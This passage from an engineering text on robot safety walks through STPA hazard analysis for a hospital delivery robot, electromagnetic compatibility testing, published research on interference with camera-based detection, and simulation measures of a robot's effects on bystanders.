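The student compiled the list by brainstorming, without surveying a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues say that this would not be enough for a commercial product. For the hospital robot, a person at a desk can think of beds and running staff, but would have to walk the corridor at the change of shift to find that porters leave linen trolleys in the alcoves.

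These trials show that people can use the method after a short introduction and produce plausible entries. The researchers couldn't tell what share of a robot's real hazards the method finds, because they had no records of accidents with these robots to compare the entries with.

### The first two steps of STPA

An environmental list includes the emergency team but doesn't explain why the robot would stop in the team's way. Analysts using STPA look for the reason in commands and feedback. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, applies the method's four steps to a driverless vehicle that moves goods around an industrial site.

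In step one, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, without naming single parts and without the word "unsafe", which would only beg the question. For the hospital robot, the team might write:

- Loss 1: a person dies or suffers an injury.
- Loss 2: treatment starts late.
- Hazard 1: the robot leaves less than 1.9 metres clear on a route that an emergency team is using (losses 1 and 2).
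- Hazard 2: the robot keeps a fire door from closing (loss 1).

Each hazard can be rewritten as a safety constraint that rules it out. Hazard 1 becomes "the robot must leave at least 1.9 metres clear on any route that an emergency team is using". The constraint leaves the designers free to choose between a narrower robot, a wider corridor and a different schedule.

The team also decides in this step what to leave out, and it can miss a hazard as a result. Berger assumes that the vehicle can brake within the distance it observes. The vehicle needs about 15 metres to stop from full speed on dry asphalt, but its safety sensors detect people only up to 4 metres away. Its lidar and radar may have enough range, but nobody checks this in the analysis because of the assumption.

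Step two is a drawing of who controls what. Arrows pointing down stand for commands, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. For the hospital robot, it would contain these links:

| Controller | Controls | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet software | Robot | Destination, route, hold | Position, battery level |
| Robot's learned controller | Wheels and brakes | Drive, steer, stop | Camera images, distances, wheel speed |
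| Ward staff | Robot | Emergency stop button | What they see |
| Hospital switchboard | Emergency team | Call with a location | Team confirms |

The switchboard has the emergency team's destination, and the fleet software has the robot's location, but no arrow in the diagram connects the two. Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the control structure can expose such a flaw before the analysis itself begins. Here, the flaw is that a controller has to choose a command without the information it needs to choose well.

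They also point out that a control structure usually doesn't capture physical relationships, such as how close two things are. This limitation matters a great deal for side effects. The robot and the monitor by the ward door exchange no commands, so the monitor isn't in the drawing, even if the robot passes within 30 centimetres of it. The width of the corridor is missing too. The team has to add both from an environmental list or a site visit.

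### Four ways in which a command can be unsafe

In step three, the team takes each command and asks how it could cause a hazard. There are four types: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too short or too long a time. Applied to the command "stop", they yield:

| Type | Unsafe stop command |
|---|---|
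| Not given | The controller does not command a stop when a patient steps out of a ward, and the robot hits the patient |
| Given | The controller commands a stop in the narrow corridor while an emergency team approaches |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller commands a stop before the robot has fully left a fire doorway |
| Too short or too long | The controller releases the stop when the first nurse has passed, and the robot drives into the bed behind her |

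An FMEA would easily produce the first row, since a robot that fails to stop has an obvious fault. The second row describes a robot that works properly. The team finds it because STPA requires them to ask when giving a command would be harmful, even if everybody regards the command as safe. An engineer who had asked this about Waymo's horn or its request for confirmation at dark traffic lights might have thought of the parking lot or the blackout.

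The four types don't include the situation, though. Someone who knows hospitals has to add "while an emergency team approaches." Berger suggests listing the operating situations in step one to avoid missing such cases, and the environmental list is useful again here.

### From the stop command to a test

In step four, the team looks for reasons why the controller would give the unsafe command, or why a safe command would not have the intended effect. Berger turns this into questions, such as how a controller could hold a false belief about the situation. For the stop in front of an emergency team, the answers might be:

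- In training, stopping for people never caused harm, so the controller learned to treat running staff like any other pedestrians.
- The switchboard's call doesn't reach the fleet software.
- A ward nurse hears the alarm and presses the robot's stop button to be safe.
- The controller correctly sends the robot into an alcove, but a linen trolley is already there.

The designers now need a rule that they can build and test. Suppose they decide that the robot should pull into the nearest alcove. In the worst case, this alcove lies towards the approaching team. If the alcove is x metres away, the robot drives at speed v and it needs p seconds to park, it must finish before the team arrives there:

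x/v + p ≤ (D − x)/u

Here D is the distance between the robot and the team when the robot learns that they are coming, and u is the team's speed. Suppose the team runs at 3 metres per second and parking takes 4 seconds. If the longest clear view along the corridor is 45 metres, D is at most 45 metres for a robot that relies on its own sensors.

With an alcove every 20 metres, the robot can be 10 metres from the nearest one. It needs 10/0.8 + 4 = 16.5 seconds to get in, but the team reaches the alcove after 35/3 ≈ 11.7 seconds, so the robot is still manoeuvring in front of the bed for almost five seconds. The hospital could add alcoves until they are 12 metres apart. It could also keep the existing alcoves and send each emergency call to the fleet software, which would only have to warn the robot five seconds earlier than its own sensors do.

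The complete chain then runs as follows:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | Treatment starts late |
| Hazard | Less than 1.9 metres clear on an emergency route in use |
| Unsafe command | Stop, given in the narrow corridor while a team approaches |
| Loss scenario | The emergency call doesn't reach the fleet software |
| Design constraint | The robot must receive the call while the team is at least 60 metres away, and be in an alcove before the team gets there |
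| Test | Four people run with a bed towards a robot halfway between two alcoves, and an observer measures the clear width when they reach it |

A tester should repeat the run with the message blocked, with a trolley in the alcove and with a second robot in the corridor. The robot passes only if it leaves 1.9 metres.

The new rule also creates a command, "drive to the alcove", which may send the robot towards people who are running at it. The team has to take this command through steps three and four as well. For instance, if a trolley blocks the alcove, the robot has driven 10 metres closer to the emergency team for nothing.

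A team can reach step four and still write unhelpful requirements. One of Berger's sample requirements is to check the vehicle's control algorithm "for all possible scenarios", which no tester could do. Berger concedes that the samples lack technical detail because the case was imaginary and the team had no technical experts. Another sample requirement, proper training for the remote operator, depends on a person reacting in time, as Vy's main protection in Gothenburg did. Dogramadzi and colleagues follow robot standards in putting instructions to users last, for cases where neither a harmless design nor an automatic safeguard is possible.

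### Ranking what the team finds

According to Berger, an STPA can yield hundreds or thousands of unsafe commands and loss scenarios, and the method itself doesn't rank them. VTT's guide therefore adds a scoring scheme from an earlier study by Kim, Lundteigen and colleagues. The team rates each unsafe command from 1 to 5 on three criteria and multiplies the ratings:

command score = severity × time pressure × lack of knowledge

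Time pressure is high if the command leads to a loss quickly. Lack of knowledge is high if the analysts know little about the command and its effects. The team can drop commands with low scores before step four. It then rates each remaining loss scenario for likelihood and, again, for lack of knowledge:

scenario score = command score × likelihood × lack of knowledge

The stop in front of the emergency team might score 5 × 5 × 3 = 75, out of a maximum of 125. If the assessors rate the lost message 2 for likelihood and 3 for lack of knowledge, that scenario scores 75 × 2 × 3 = 450. The trolley in the alcove, rated 4 for likelihood and 2 for lack of knowledge, scores 75 × 4 × 2 = 600 and ranks above it. But if a colleague thinks trolleys are slightly rarer and rates their likelihood 3, the two scenarios tie at 450.

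The knowledge ratings are the best idea in the scheme. They raise the priority of unfamiliar interactions, which a plain product of severity and likelihood would rank low because nobody has seen them happen. However, analysts have to rate their own ignorance, and a team that doesn't know about the trolleys may confidently give itself a 1. The multiplication is also questionable, since a severity of 4 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 2 in any measurable sense.

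Berger found that the scheme shifts work towards estimating the ratings without reducing the total. She still considers it worthwhile when the results have to influence a design. She also wants system experts closely involved in deciding which commands to drop, because nobody will look for a dropped command's loss scenarios.

### Why the probabilities are so hard to estimate

Dogramadzi and colleagues wanted to calculate failure probabilities for their rescue robot with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual faults to give the probability of an accident. They could have obtained figures for the hardware from reliability tests, but figures for software errors and human mistakes were far harder to find. They also doubted that the hardware figures would hold in a disaster area.

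Even tested parts can fail more often than their makers expect. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

The events in an interaction are seldom independent, which adds a further problem. Suppose emergency teams use the hospital corridor four times a day and the robot stands in its narrow part 10% of the time. If the two are independent, they meet 0.4 times a day, or 146 times a year. But an emergency call may also reserve the lifts, so that the robot is waiting in the corridor just when the team comes through. If the robot is therefore in the narrow part during 50% of emergencies, they meet 730 times a year. The difference comes from how the lifts work, so it would not appear in any reliability data for the robot.

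The team can act on this hazard without an exact probability, because both estimates are far too high for a hospital to accept. The probability matters more when a remedy is expensive and the event seems rare. In that case, giving a range and stating which assumption affects it most is more honest than giving a single figure.

### How well the methods work

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, analysts using STPA found all the causes of accidents that older methods found, and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. In some cases the system had already had an accident that nobody had told the analysts about, and only those using STPA found its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

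The blind test is a good one because it compares the analysts' results with a real event. But Leveson created STPA, and the handbook cites workshop presentations for these claims without giving the number of hazards, analysts or hours.

An independent comparison by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, had a more modest result. They applied both methods to a system that prevents cars from running into the vehicle in front. Both methods revealed almost all the types of hazard in the study. FMEA revealed more hazards from failed components, while STPA revealed more from software errors. STPA was only slightly ahead on interactions between components, where it should have its greatest advantage. The study covered one system, so results could differ for a machine with more going on around it.

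The number of hazards a method finds is a doubtful measure of its quality, because it depends on how finely the team divides the system. If an analyst draws 12 commands and checks each for four types in five situations, there are 240 cases. Splitting every command in two doubles that to 480, but the analyst learns nothing new about the robot. A method that produces more cases may therefore find more dangers or may just describe the same ones more often.

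The people doing the analysis matter at least as much as the method. Dogramadzi and colleagues could analyse the care-home robot because most people know what a home contains, but they struggled with rescue work. Berger recommends a team led by somebody experienced in STPA, with at least one expert on the system. She finds STPA awkward to do in a group because it involves so much text, so she has one person write while the others contribute ideas and check the result.

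Long tables also make clerical errors more likely. Berger's example lists causes for unsafe command 1.4, but the table of unsafe commands ends at 1.3. She acknowledges that the links between entries were hard to track in Excel and Visio.

A company could check its own work by having two teams analyse the same robot separately. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and the other 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team has found half of what the first one found. If it is equally good at finding everything else, its 30 hazards are half of the total:

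estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

If two teams look for hazards separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate the total number of hazards. If the estimate is about 60 and the teams have listed 50 between them, about 10 are missing. Biologists estimate fish stocks the same way. The estimate is usually too low for hazards, because both teams find the obvious ones and tend to overlook the obscure ones. It is still a useful warning, because little overlap between the lists means the search is far from finished.

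### Language models as analysts

The main complaint about hazard analysis is that it takes too much work. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers outside aviation and similar fields rarely do it because it takes too long and requires expertise they lack. They propose having a language model do part of the work while people make the important decisions.

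They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o on an app that recommends hiking trails. The app has no moving parts, so the result applies only partly to robots. The model helped them list 20 groups of people and organisations with a stake in the app, and 145 losses they might suffer. They obtained 1,159 hazards from these losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. The model then helped merge similar hazards under human supervision, leaving 50.

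Hong and colleagues say that some of the hazards would not have occurred to them otherwise, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas, which is a side effect in the sense used here. Other hazards among the 50 are weaker. One is that the app lacks a central dashboard for monitoring performance, which is a missing remedy rather than a harmful state. Leveson and Thomas warn against settling on particular solutions so early, because a team may then overlook better ones.

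These figures measure how much the model can produce, but a developer also needs to know how many of its proposals are useful, how many are wrong and what it has missed. To measure the first two, an expert has to judge every entry. At one minute each, 1,159 hazards would take more than 19 hours, so checking the list would use up much of the time saved by having the model write it. Merging similar entries first is quicker, but a rare and serious hazard can be lost when it is merged into a general one. To measure what the model missed, the developer needs an independent list or a record of real incidents.

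Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT carry out STPA on an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand, and compared it with people. They judged it too unreliable to work without human intervention, but thought it could outperform human experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. Prompts tailored to STPA improved the results, while general advice on prompting made no significant difference. The models in both studies are several generations old, and newer ones probably do better.

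A better model would still lack information about the particular building. Its training data includes text about hospitals, so it would quite likely suggest hazards involving the emergency team and the fire doors for the delivery robot. It can't take into account that porters leave trolleys in the alcoves unless somebody supplies that information. The student who brainstormed about care homes had the same limitation, though the model works much faster.

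Two runs of one model are also a poor substitute for two teams, because both runs may find the same hazards and miss the same ones. If they list 40 and 30 hazards and share 27, the formula gives a total of about 44, of which they have found 43. The search would then look almost complete even if both runs had missed many hazards.

### If no list can be complete

Critics can object that all of this work produces a list, and that the accident will come from something that isn't on it. Dogramadzi and colleagues agree that nobody can formally guarantee a complete list of hazards, because there is no clear limit to how long a machine will be used or what surroundings it will meet. Their categories are complete only in the sense that everything fits into one of them. A helium balloon drifting down the corridor from the children's ward counts as a moving object without a purpose, but an analyst could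 consider that category without thinking of balloons.

Considering things in combination makes the problem worse. If the hospital list has 40 kinds of things and the team considers six ways for each encounter to go wrong, there are 240 cases, which take 20 hours at five minutes each. Pairs of things, such as an emergency team and a trolley in the alcove, give 780 × 6 = 4,680 cases and take 390 hours. Groups of three give more than 59,000 cases. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect that for robots with many tasks and many workplaces, designers will no longer be able to claim that they have identified all reasonably foreseeable hazards.

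They suggest that such robots will have to recognise unfamiliar things and work out safe behaviour for themselves. One weakness of this research proposal is that a controller that mistakes hair for dust doesn't detect anything unfamiliar.

The list of causes doesn't have to be complete if the constraint is broad enough. "Leave 1.9 metres clear on an emergency route" applies whatever the reason the robot has stopped. If the designers meet it by routing the robot through a service corridor, the emergency route stays clear whether the cause is a flat battery, a controller error, a nurse pressing the stop button or something nobody has thought of. The alcove rule is weaker here because it works only while the robot can still move. The team can therefore use its list of causes to compare designs and prefer the one that depends on the fewest of them.

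This answer fails if step one leaves out the loss. The hospital robot could meet every constraint about corridors and doors and still keep patients awake by beeping at each turn, much as Waymo's cars kept people awake in San Francisco by honking. Hong and colleagues deliberately include people whom a product affects only indirectly, and a language model's long lists may be worth reading for this purpose. If the hospital's list had included patients who sleep beside the corridor, somebody would probably have asked about the beep.

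## Laboratory tests for interference

The environmental list for the hospital robot includes a patient monitor beside a ward door. An electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) laboratory measures how much radio and motor noise the robot emits, because analysts can't work this out on paper. The laboratory also exposes the robot to signals like those from other equipment, because interference with its camera may cause it to drive into the monitor's stand.

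### Measuring what the machine emits

The measurement takes place in a steel room that keeps out broadcasts and phone signals. Foam cones on the walls absorb the machine's radio waves so they don't bounce back. The machine stands on a turntable, and an antenna 3 or 10 metres away feeds a receiver. Engineers record the background with the machine switched off, then switch it on, turn it and step the receiver through the frequencies.

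They state field strength in decibels above one microvolt per metre (dBµV/m), where every 20 dB is a factor of ten. At each frequency,

field strength = receiver voltage + antenna factor + cable loss

The antenna factor describes how much voltage the antenna delivers for a given field. With an antenna factor of 12 dB and a cable loss of 3 dB, a receiver reading of 18 dBµV at 150 MHz corresponds to a field of 33 dBµV/m.

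The engineers then compare the result with a limit line. For broadband noise from road vehicles, UNECE's *Regulation No 10 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2012) sets the limit at 32 dBµV/m from 30 to 75 MHz, measured at 10 metres. The limit then rises with the logarithm of the frequency to 43 dBµV/m at 400 MHz and stays there up to 1 GHz. At 150 MHz it is 36.6 dBµV/m, so a reading of 33 dBµV/m passes.

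Even 43 dBµV/m is only about 0.00014 volts per metre. The limits are this low to protect radio reception, because receivers work with very weak signals. Such noise is unlikely to disturb a patient monitor that withstands 3 V/m, even at close range.

The greater danger to the monitor comes from emissions that the limits do not cover. The UN regulation excludes signals that a transmitter sends on purpose, so the robot's Wi-Fi, which produces about 1.7 V/m at one metre, would not count against it if it were a road vehicle. Other rules cap the transmitter's power, but not how close the robot may drive to a monitor. The regulation's radiated limits also start at 30 MHz, although motor drives produce radio noise well below that. Between 150 kHz and 30 MHz, the regulation limits radio noise only on the cables of a vehicle that is charging.

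### Exposing the machine to a field

For the immunity test, a signal generator and an amplifier drive the antenna. The shielded room now keeps the test signals in, because they could disturb aircraft beacons and emergency radio, according to the trade magazine Interference Technology. Engineers usually calibrate the field in the empty room, then put the machine in place and step through the frequencies while they watch how the machine responds.

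The levels for medical devices come from IEC 60601-1-2. *Changes for Medical Equipment IEC 60601-1*, a guide from the test laboratory NTS, summarises that standard. The levels for vehicles come from UNECE's 2012 text.

| | Road vehicle | Medical device in a hospital | Medical device in a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 30 V/m | 3 V/m | 10 V/m |
| Frequencies | 20–2,000 MHz | 80–2,700 MHz | 80–2,700 MHz |
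| Exceptions | at least 25 V/m in up to a tenth of the band | up to 28 V/m at frequencies of nearby radios | up to 28 V/m at frequencies of nearby radios |

The medical test signal rises and falls by 80% a thousand times a second, so a nominal 3 V/m peaks at 5.4 V/m. Some makers declare no more than the basic level. A device manual on ManualsLib lists 3 V/m from 80 MHz to 2.7 GHz and refers to a separate table for nearby radios. The higher levels for nearby radios matter for the hospital robot, whose 0.1 W transmitter produces 3 V/m at 58 centimetres but 28 V/m only at 6 centimetres.

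Both standards have changed to cover new sources of interference. Edition 4.1 of the medical standard adds tests with magnetic fields at three frequencies, including the 13.56 MHz used by contactless cards. It came out in September 2020, according to In Compliance's *Performing Proximity Magnetic Fields Immunity Testing*. The vehicle regulation's 07 series of amendments took effect in June 2025. It extends the immunity test to 6 GHz and adds pulses that imitate radar, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *Key Changes in ECE R.10 Revision 007* (2025). Applus+ IDIADA's *New Series 07 of Amendments to UN R10 Regulation on Electromagnetic Compatibility* (2025) explains that authorities cannot refuse new approvals under the older series until September 2029.

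Engineers use letters to grade how a device responds to short pulses on a vehicle's supply lines. A device gets an A if it works as designed throughout, a B if it drifts out of tolerance but recovers by itself, a C if it stops working but recovers by itself, and a D if somebody has to reset it. The vehicle regulation is stricter for radio fields and allows no degradation of "immunity related functions" such as brakes, steering, airbags, wipers, indicators and the horn.

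The letter grades are based on how the device recovers, not where it was at the time. A delivery robot that freezes for five seconds and then drives on would get a C whether it stopped in an empty storeroom or in front of an emergency team with a bed.

### Choosing an operating mode

A machine's noise depends on what it is doing, so someone has to choose what it does in the test chamber. Under the vehicle regulation, the test laboratory and the manufacturer write a plan that lists the operating mode, the functions to stimulate and monitor, and the pass criteria. For emissions tests, the usual advice is to pick the modes that emit most, as the equipment supplier ATEC recommends for medical devices.

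For a vacuum cleaner with one motor, that means full power. For the hospital robot, the learned controller determines how often the wheels correct their course, how much the computer processes and perhaps when the robot sends video to remote staff. Suppose the limit at one frequency is 40 dBµV/m and the robot's parts contribute the following invented amounts. The lift radio's share is stray noise, not its wanted signal.

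| Mode | Motors | Computer | Lift radio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | off | 25 | off | 25.0 |
| Driving in an empty corridor | 34 | 30 | off | 35.5 |
| Calling a lift while standing | off | 25 | 37 | 37.3 |
| Moving through a dense crowd | 37 | 35 | off | 39.1 |
| Calling a lift in a dense crowd | 37 | 35 | 37 | 41.2 |

Each total is the sum of the noise powers, because the noise sources are unrelated. A laboratory that tests only the first four modes would pass the robot. The total in the last row exceeds the limit, and that mode occurs whenever the robot edges towards a busy lift during visiting hours.

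A test can miss noise from a brief operating mode even if the mode is in the plan. A receiver that covers 30 MHz to 1 GHz in steps of 60 kHz makes about 16,000 steps, so a quick first scan at a hundredth of a second per step takes nearly three minutes. If a lift call lasts two seconds, the receiver covers about 1% of the range in that time and will probably be at the wrong frequency when the noise appears. The engineers can make the robot repeat the call throughout the scan, or use a newer kind of receiver that captures many frequencies at once, which the 07 series now allows.

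Emissions also depend on load, temperature and supply voltage. Pissoort and Armstrong, in *Why is the IEEE Developing a Standard on Managing Risks*, cite a motor drive that engineers tested at 25°C with a light load. At 40°C, with a full load and a supply voltage 10% higher, it emitted 20 dB more, a tenfold increase in field strength. Testing each of the five modes above at two loads, two temperatures and two voltages would take 40 runs.

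The dense crowd is the hardest mode to stage because people can't stand in the chamber during an immunity test, and the robot's cameras pick up only foam cones. If its wheels turn on rollers while the picture stays still, the controller may detect wheel slip and stop. Engineers could replace the controller with a script that turns the wheels at constant speed, but that would remove the corrections and computing load they wanted to measure. Playing recorded camera images into the computer restores both. This works well for emissions tests but poorly for immunity tests, because the recording bypasses the camera that the field might disturb.

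Vehicle regulators have faced the same problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a revised Supplement to the 07 series of amendments* (2026) summarises a draft under which the automated driving system (ADS) must be running during the test. If it can't run in a laboratory, the manufacturer may use another method with the approval authority's consent. The version adopted in June 2026 adds an "Active ADS Mode" to the existing conditions of driving at 50 km/h and braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 3 to the 07 series of amendments* (2026). That September, the responsible working group was still discussing how to carry out such tests, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

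### Wrong answers that look normal

An observer can see a wiper stop or hear a horn sound when interference causes a fault. Perception software may return a wrong answer in the normal format, with high confidence and no error message. If an electromagnetic field made the hospital robot's camera software miss people, the robot would still pass a test in an empty chamber, because "nobody there" would be the correct answer and the robot would be right to keep driving.

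To check for errors in the software's output, the laboratory could put a dummy in front of the robot, record the output for every camera frame and compare it with the dummy's known position. It should also run the test without the dummy, to catch false detections that would make the robot brake unnecessarily. In both tests, it should record the software's confidence values. If the robot reacts to anything above 0.5 and a field lowers the dummy's score from 0.9 to 0.55, the robot still stops for the dummy, but it might not stop for a person in dim light.

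The time spent at each frequency, called the dwell time, affects whether the test catches occasional errors. Suppose a field makes the software miss the dummy in 1% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in two seconds, or 60 frames, is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. In 20 seconds the chance drops to 0.2%. But a medical-style sweep in steps of 1% has about 350 frequencies, and engineers repeat it for four sides of the machine and two orientations of the antenna. For a single operating mode, this takes about an hour and a half at two seconds per step and almost 16 hours at 20 seconds. Minimum dwell time was also on the vehicle working group's agenda in September 2026.

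Checking the camera picture is not a substitute for testing the perception model. People usually test an analogue camera link by watching the video and grading its quality. Purcell and Eising (2022), in *Classification of electromagnetic interference induced image noise in an analog video link*, describe this method as open to inconsistency, and they trained neural networks to grade the noise instead. This should make the grades more consistent, but they still don't show how a perception model will interpret the picture.

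### Experiments with disturbed cameras

Most experiments on this subject come from security research, where researchers deliberately disturb the camera. In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang and Yang (2024) point out that developers often evaluate detection models on complete and accurate images. Injected interference adds noise or removes parts of the scene, causing the models to detect objects incorrectly.

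*Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) describes a procedure that an EMC laboratory could adopt. The researchers displayed 93 street scenes on a screen and recorded them with an image sensor, with and without interference. They labelled the people, vehicles and traffic lights by hand and ran six detection models on the images. Their scores included precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. A robot working near people may miss pedestrians if recall drops and brake unnecessarily if precision drops.

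Such experiments can use very strong fields. For *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), researchers held a coil parallel to a Samsung phone and measured about 192 V/m and 175 milligauss at the coil's centre. The interference disrupted the timing of the camera's pixel readout and put vertical bars across the picture. How well it confused face recognition depended on the model and on how strict a match was required.

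That electric field is more than six times the vehicle test level. The coil's magnetic field, which the researchers expect to matter most, was 175 times as strong as the 1 milligauss field of a radio wave at the test's 30 V/m. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a camera that passed the vehicle test would fail in traffic. It is more relevant to sources right beside the camera, such as the robot's own motor cable, whose fields a distant antenna doesn't reproduce.

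Light can have a similar effect. In *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), Sebastian Köhler and colleagues at Oxford shone a flickering laser at cameras that read their image row by row, which produced stripes in the image. With well-chosen settings, the stripes hid up to 75% of the objects that detection models had found. Common measures of image distortion did not reveal the attack, which is a further reason to check detections instead of picture quality.

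A passing machine would cause the worst interference only if it happened to emit the most disruptive frequency, just as only certain tones disturb drone gyroscopes. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

### Managing disturbance as a safety risk

Some engineers think that testing a machine at fixed levels of interference can never show that it is safe. The international standards body IEC (2016) addresses this concern with a method, IEC 61000-1-2, that treats interference as one possible cause of dangerous failure. IEEE 1848, from the engineering association IEEE (2020), gives practical techniques for use in the design of digital equipment and throughout its life.

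A team that works this way starts with the disturbances the machine may meet during its life and the functions that could become dangerous. It then designs the machine to detect the effects of a disturbance and correct them, switch to a backup or enter a safe state. Common measures are error-correcting codes, backup power supplies, and separate channels whose results the machine compares. For medical equipment, a technical specification from IEC (2024) also includes counting how often a radio link repeats a message. The hospital robot could use this count to detect interference with its link to the lift before the link fails.

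Two channels help only if the same disturbance doesn't cause errors in both. Suppose a disturbance gives a robot's camera and lidar each a 1% chance of missing a person. If the errors are independent, both sensors miss the person once in 10,000 cases. If the sensors share a badly filtered power supply, they may fail together almost every time. The medical specification therefore recommends channels that differ electromagnetically.

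Pissoort and Armstrong set a target of 0.1 deaths per million people per year from interference, which they say demands 99.99999% confidence. Ordinary tests supposedly cover 80% to 95% of everyday disturbances, which they consider far too little. But the two percentages measure different things, because a disturbance outside the tests does not necessarily cause a death. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 disturbances a year and 50 lie outside the tests. If one in 10,000 of these 50 blinds the robot, a person is in its way one time in 100, and one collision in 1,000 is fatal, each robot would cause 0.05 deaths per million years of operation. Coverage of 95% could therefore be enough, but nobody has measured those probabilities for a learned controller.

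They also calculate how long it would take to test a simple digital device in every state. Their example has four 8-bit inputs and 16 on-off inputs, which they say can form 2⁴¹ combinations and would take 12 years to test over one tenfold range of frequencies. The correct number is 2⁴⁸ (4 × 8 + 16 = 48), which would take more than 1,600 years, so the error understates their case. Still, no engineer can test every state of a complex program even without interference, so the calculation is an argument against relying on tests alone for any software.

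The measured examples are more persuasive. Two devices passed at 100 V/m with the usual test signal, which varies smoothly a thousand times a second. But 0.01 V/m disturbed them when the signal varied at the operating frequency of one of the device's own circuits. Raising the test level tenfold would not have revealed this weakness. The laboratories found it by accident, and two cases don't show how common it is.

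With fixed limits, two laboratories that test the same robot should get nearly the same result, and a buyer can compare two products. The risk-based approach lacks these advantages because its assessments depend on the people who make them. Pissoort and Armstrong (2023), in *An Overview of IEEE Std 1848-2020*, claim only that a "competently selected" set of techniques can provide part of the evidence. Both men promote the risk-based approach, and Armstrong works as a consultant in the field.

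The design measures also have gaps. A checksum detects data that changed between the camera and the computer, but if interference distorts the image while the sensor is reading it out, the camera computes a valid checksum for the distorted image. A safe state that protects the robot's passengers or load can also block an emergency team, as any fallback stop can.

The strongest reason to keep fixed limits is that the robot's maker can't add a backup channel to another company's monitor. With fixed limits, each maker knows roughly what to expect from the other's product without the two ever meeting. Makers therefore need fixed limits for interference between products and risk-based design for the effects of a disturbance inside their own. The medical standard already combines the two approaches to some extent, since its fourth edition uses risk analysis to justify the immunity levels, according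 to the consultancy Johner Institute. Since 2023, IEEE has been working on a version of its standard for machinery that excludes medical machines such as surgical robots.

### What a test of one machine leaves out

A laboratory normally tests one machine at a time. Twelve robots that are each 5 dB below the emissions limit can together exceed it in a charging room, and ten Wi-Fi transmitters can exceed a monitor's immunity level even if one alone does not. Immunity tests also expose the machine to only one disturbance at a time. Pissoort and Armstrong cite modelling and simple tests by Michel Mardiguian in which one disturbance made equipment more vulnerable to another.

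The machine in the chamber is also usually new. Over the years, connectors corrode and solder joints crack, and a technician may forget to reattach a filter's earth wire after a repair. These faults may not affect how the robot drives, so staff may not notice that it emits more interference. A maker could check by repeating the emission test on a few robots after two years of service, but a test before release can only imitate ageing, for example by loosening a shield on purpose.

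Existing standards do not cover every device that a machine can affect. Radio tests for vehicles stop at 6 GHz, while the lidar that damaged phone cameras emits light at about 190,000 GHz. A hospital may also own a heart monitor that is older than the current immunity levels. When the laboratory knows that a robot will work near such a device, it can borrow the device, connect it to a heartbeat simulator and drive the robot past at a distance of 30 centimetres. The robot passes if the screen shows only the simulated heartbeat.

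## Simulation, staged trials and checks of the operating site

Engineers use simulation, staged encounters and site checks to study how a robot affects the traffic, passers-by and buildings around it at work. They can drive one robot past one heart monitor in a laboratory, but they can't recreate all of those surroundings there.

### Simulating a scenario

A scenario is a short scene with a layout, starting positions and a goal for everyone in it, such as a bus on a city street with a tram behind it and a wide vehicle coming the other way. The simulator contains models of the system under test, the other people and machines, and the physics of the surroundings, as *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains. At each step, often a tenth of a second, the simulator passes the controller whatever the sensors would detect, receives its command and calculates where everything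 moves next. The team repeats the scene thousands of times with different speeds, distances and weather.

The side effects seen in a simulation depend heavily on how the simulated people react. The simplest method replays recorded traffic, but the recorded drivers follow their old paths whatever the machine does, so none of them brakes in response when it stops. Other simulators give each driver a rule, such as the widely used Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates a driver's acceleration from their speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and how fast that gap is closing. The basic version assumes that drivers react instantly. A model trained on recordings of real people can imitate them more closely, but those recordings may include few encounters with a driverless bus that stops for no obvious reason.

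The crash in Gothenburg shows how much this choice matters. In the earlier reconstruction, the tram had 22.7 metres in which to stop from 28 km/h. If it could brake at 2.2 m/s², the result would depend on the simulated tram driver:

| Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 13.7 m | Tram stops 9 m behind the bus |
| 1 second | 21.5 m | Tram stops 1.2 m behind the bus |
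| 1.5 seconds | 25.4 m | Tram hits the bus at about 12 km/h |

The bus behaves identically in all three rows. A team that used instantly reacting drivers would have concluded that its braking was harmless.

### Measuring the effect on outsiders

Simulation teams often count collisions and completed trips. They need further measurements to find out what the machine did to everyone else:

| Effect | Measurement | Example |
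|---|---|---|
| Delay | Other people's total travel time with the machine, minus the total without it | A machine blocks a lane for 2 minutes and costs other drivers 30 minutes in all |
| Forced braking | Closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap), the deceleration a following driver needs | A car closing at 10 m/s from 20 m away needs 2.5 m/s² |
| Near miss | Gap ÷ closing speed, the time to collision | The same car is 2 seconds from a collision |
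| Blocked exit | Time during which the clear width is too small | The hospital robot leaves 1.6 m of the required 1.9 m for 40 seconds |
| Contact | Peak force, and the part of the body it acts on | An arm presses on a hand with 150 newtons |

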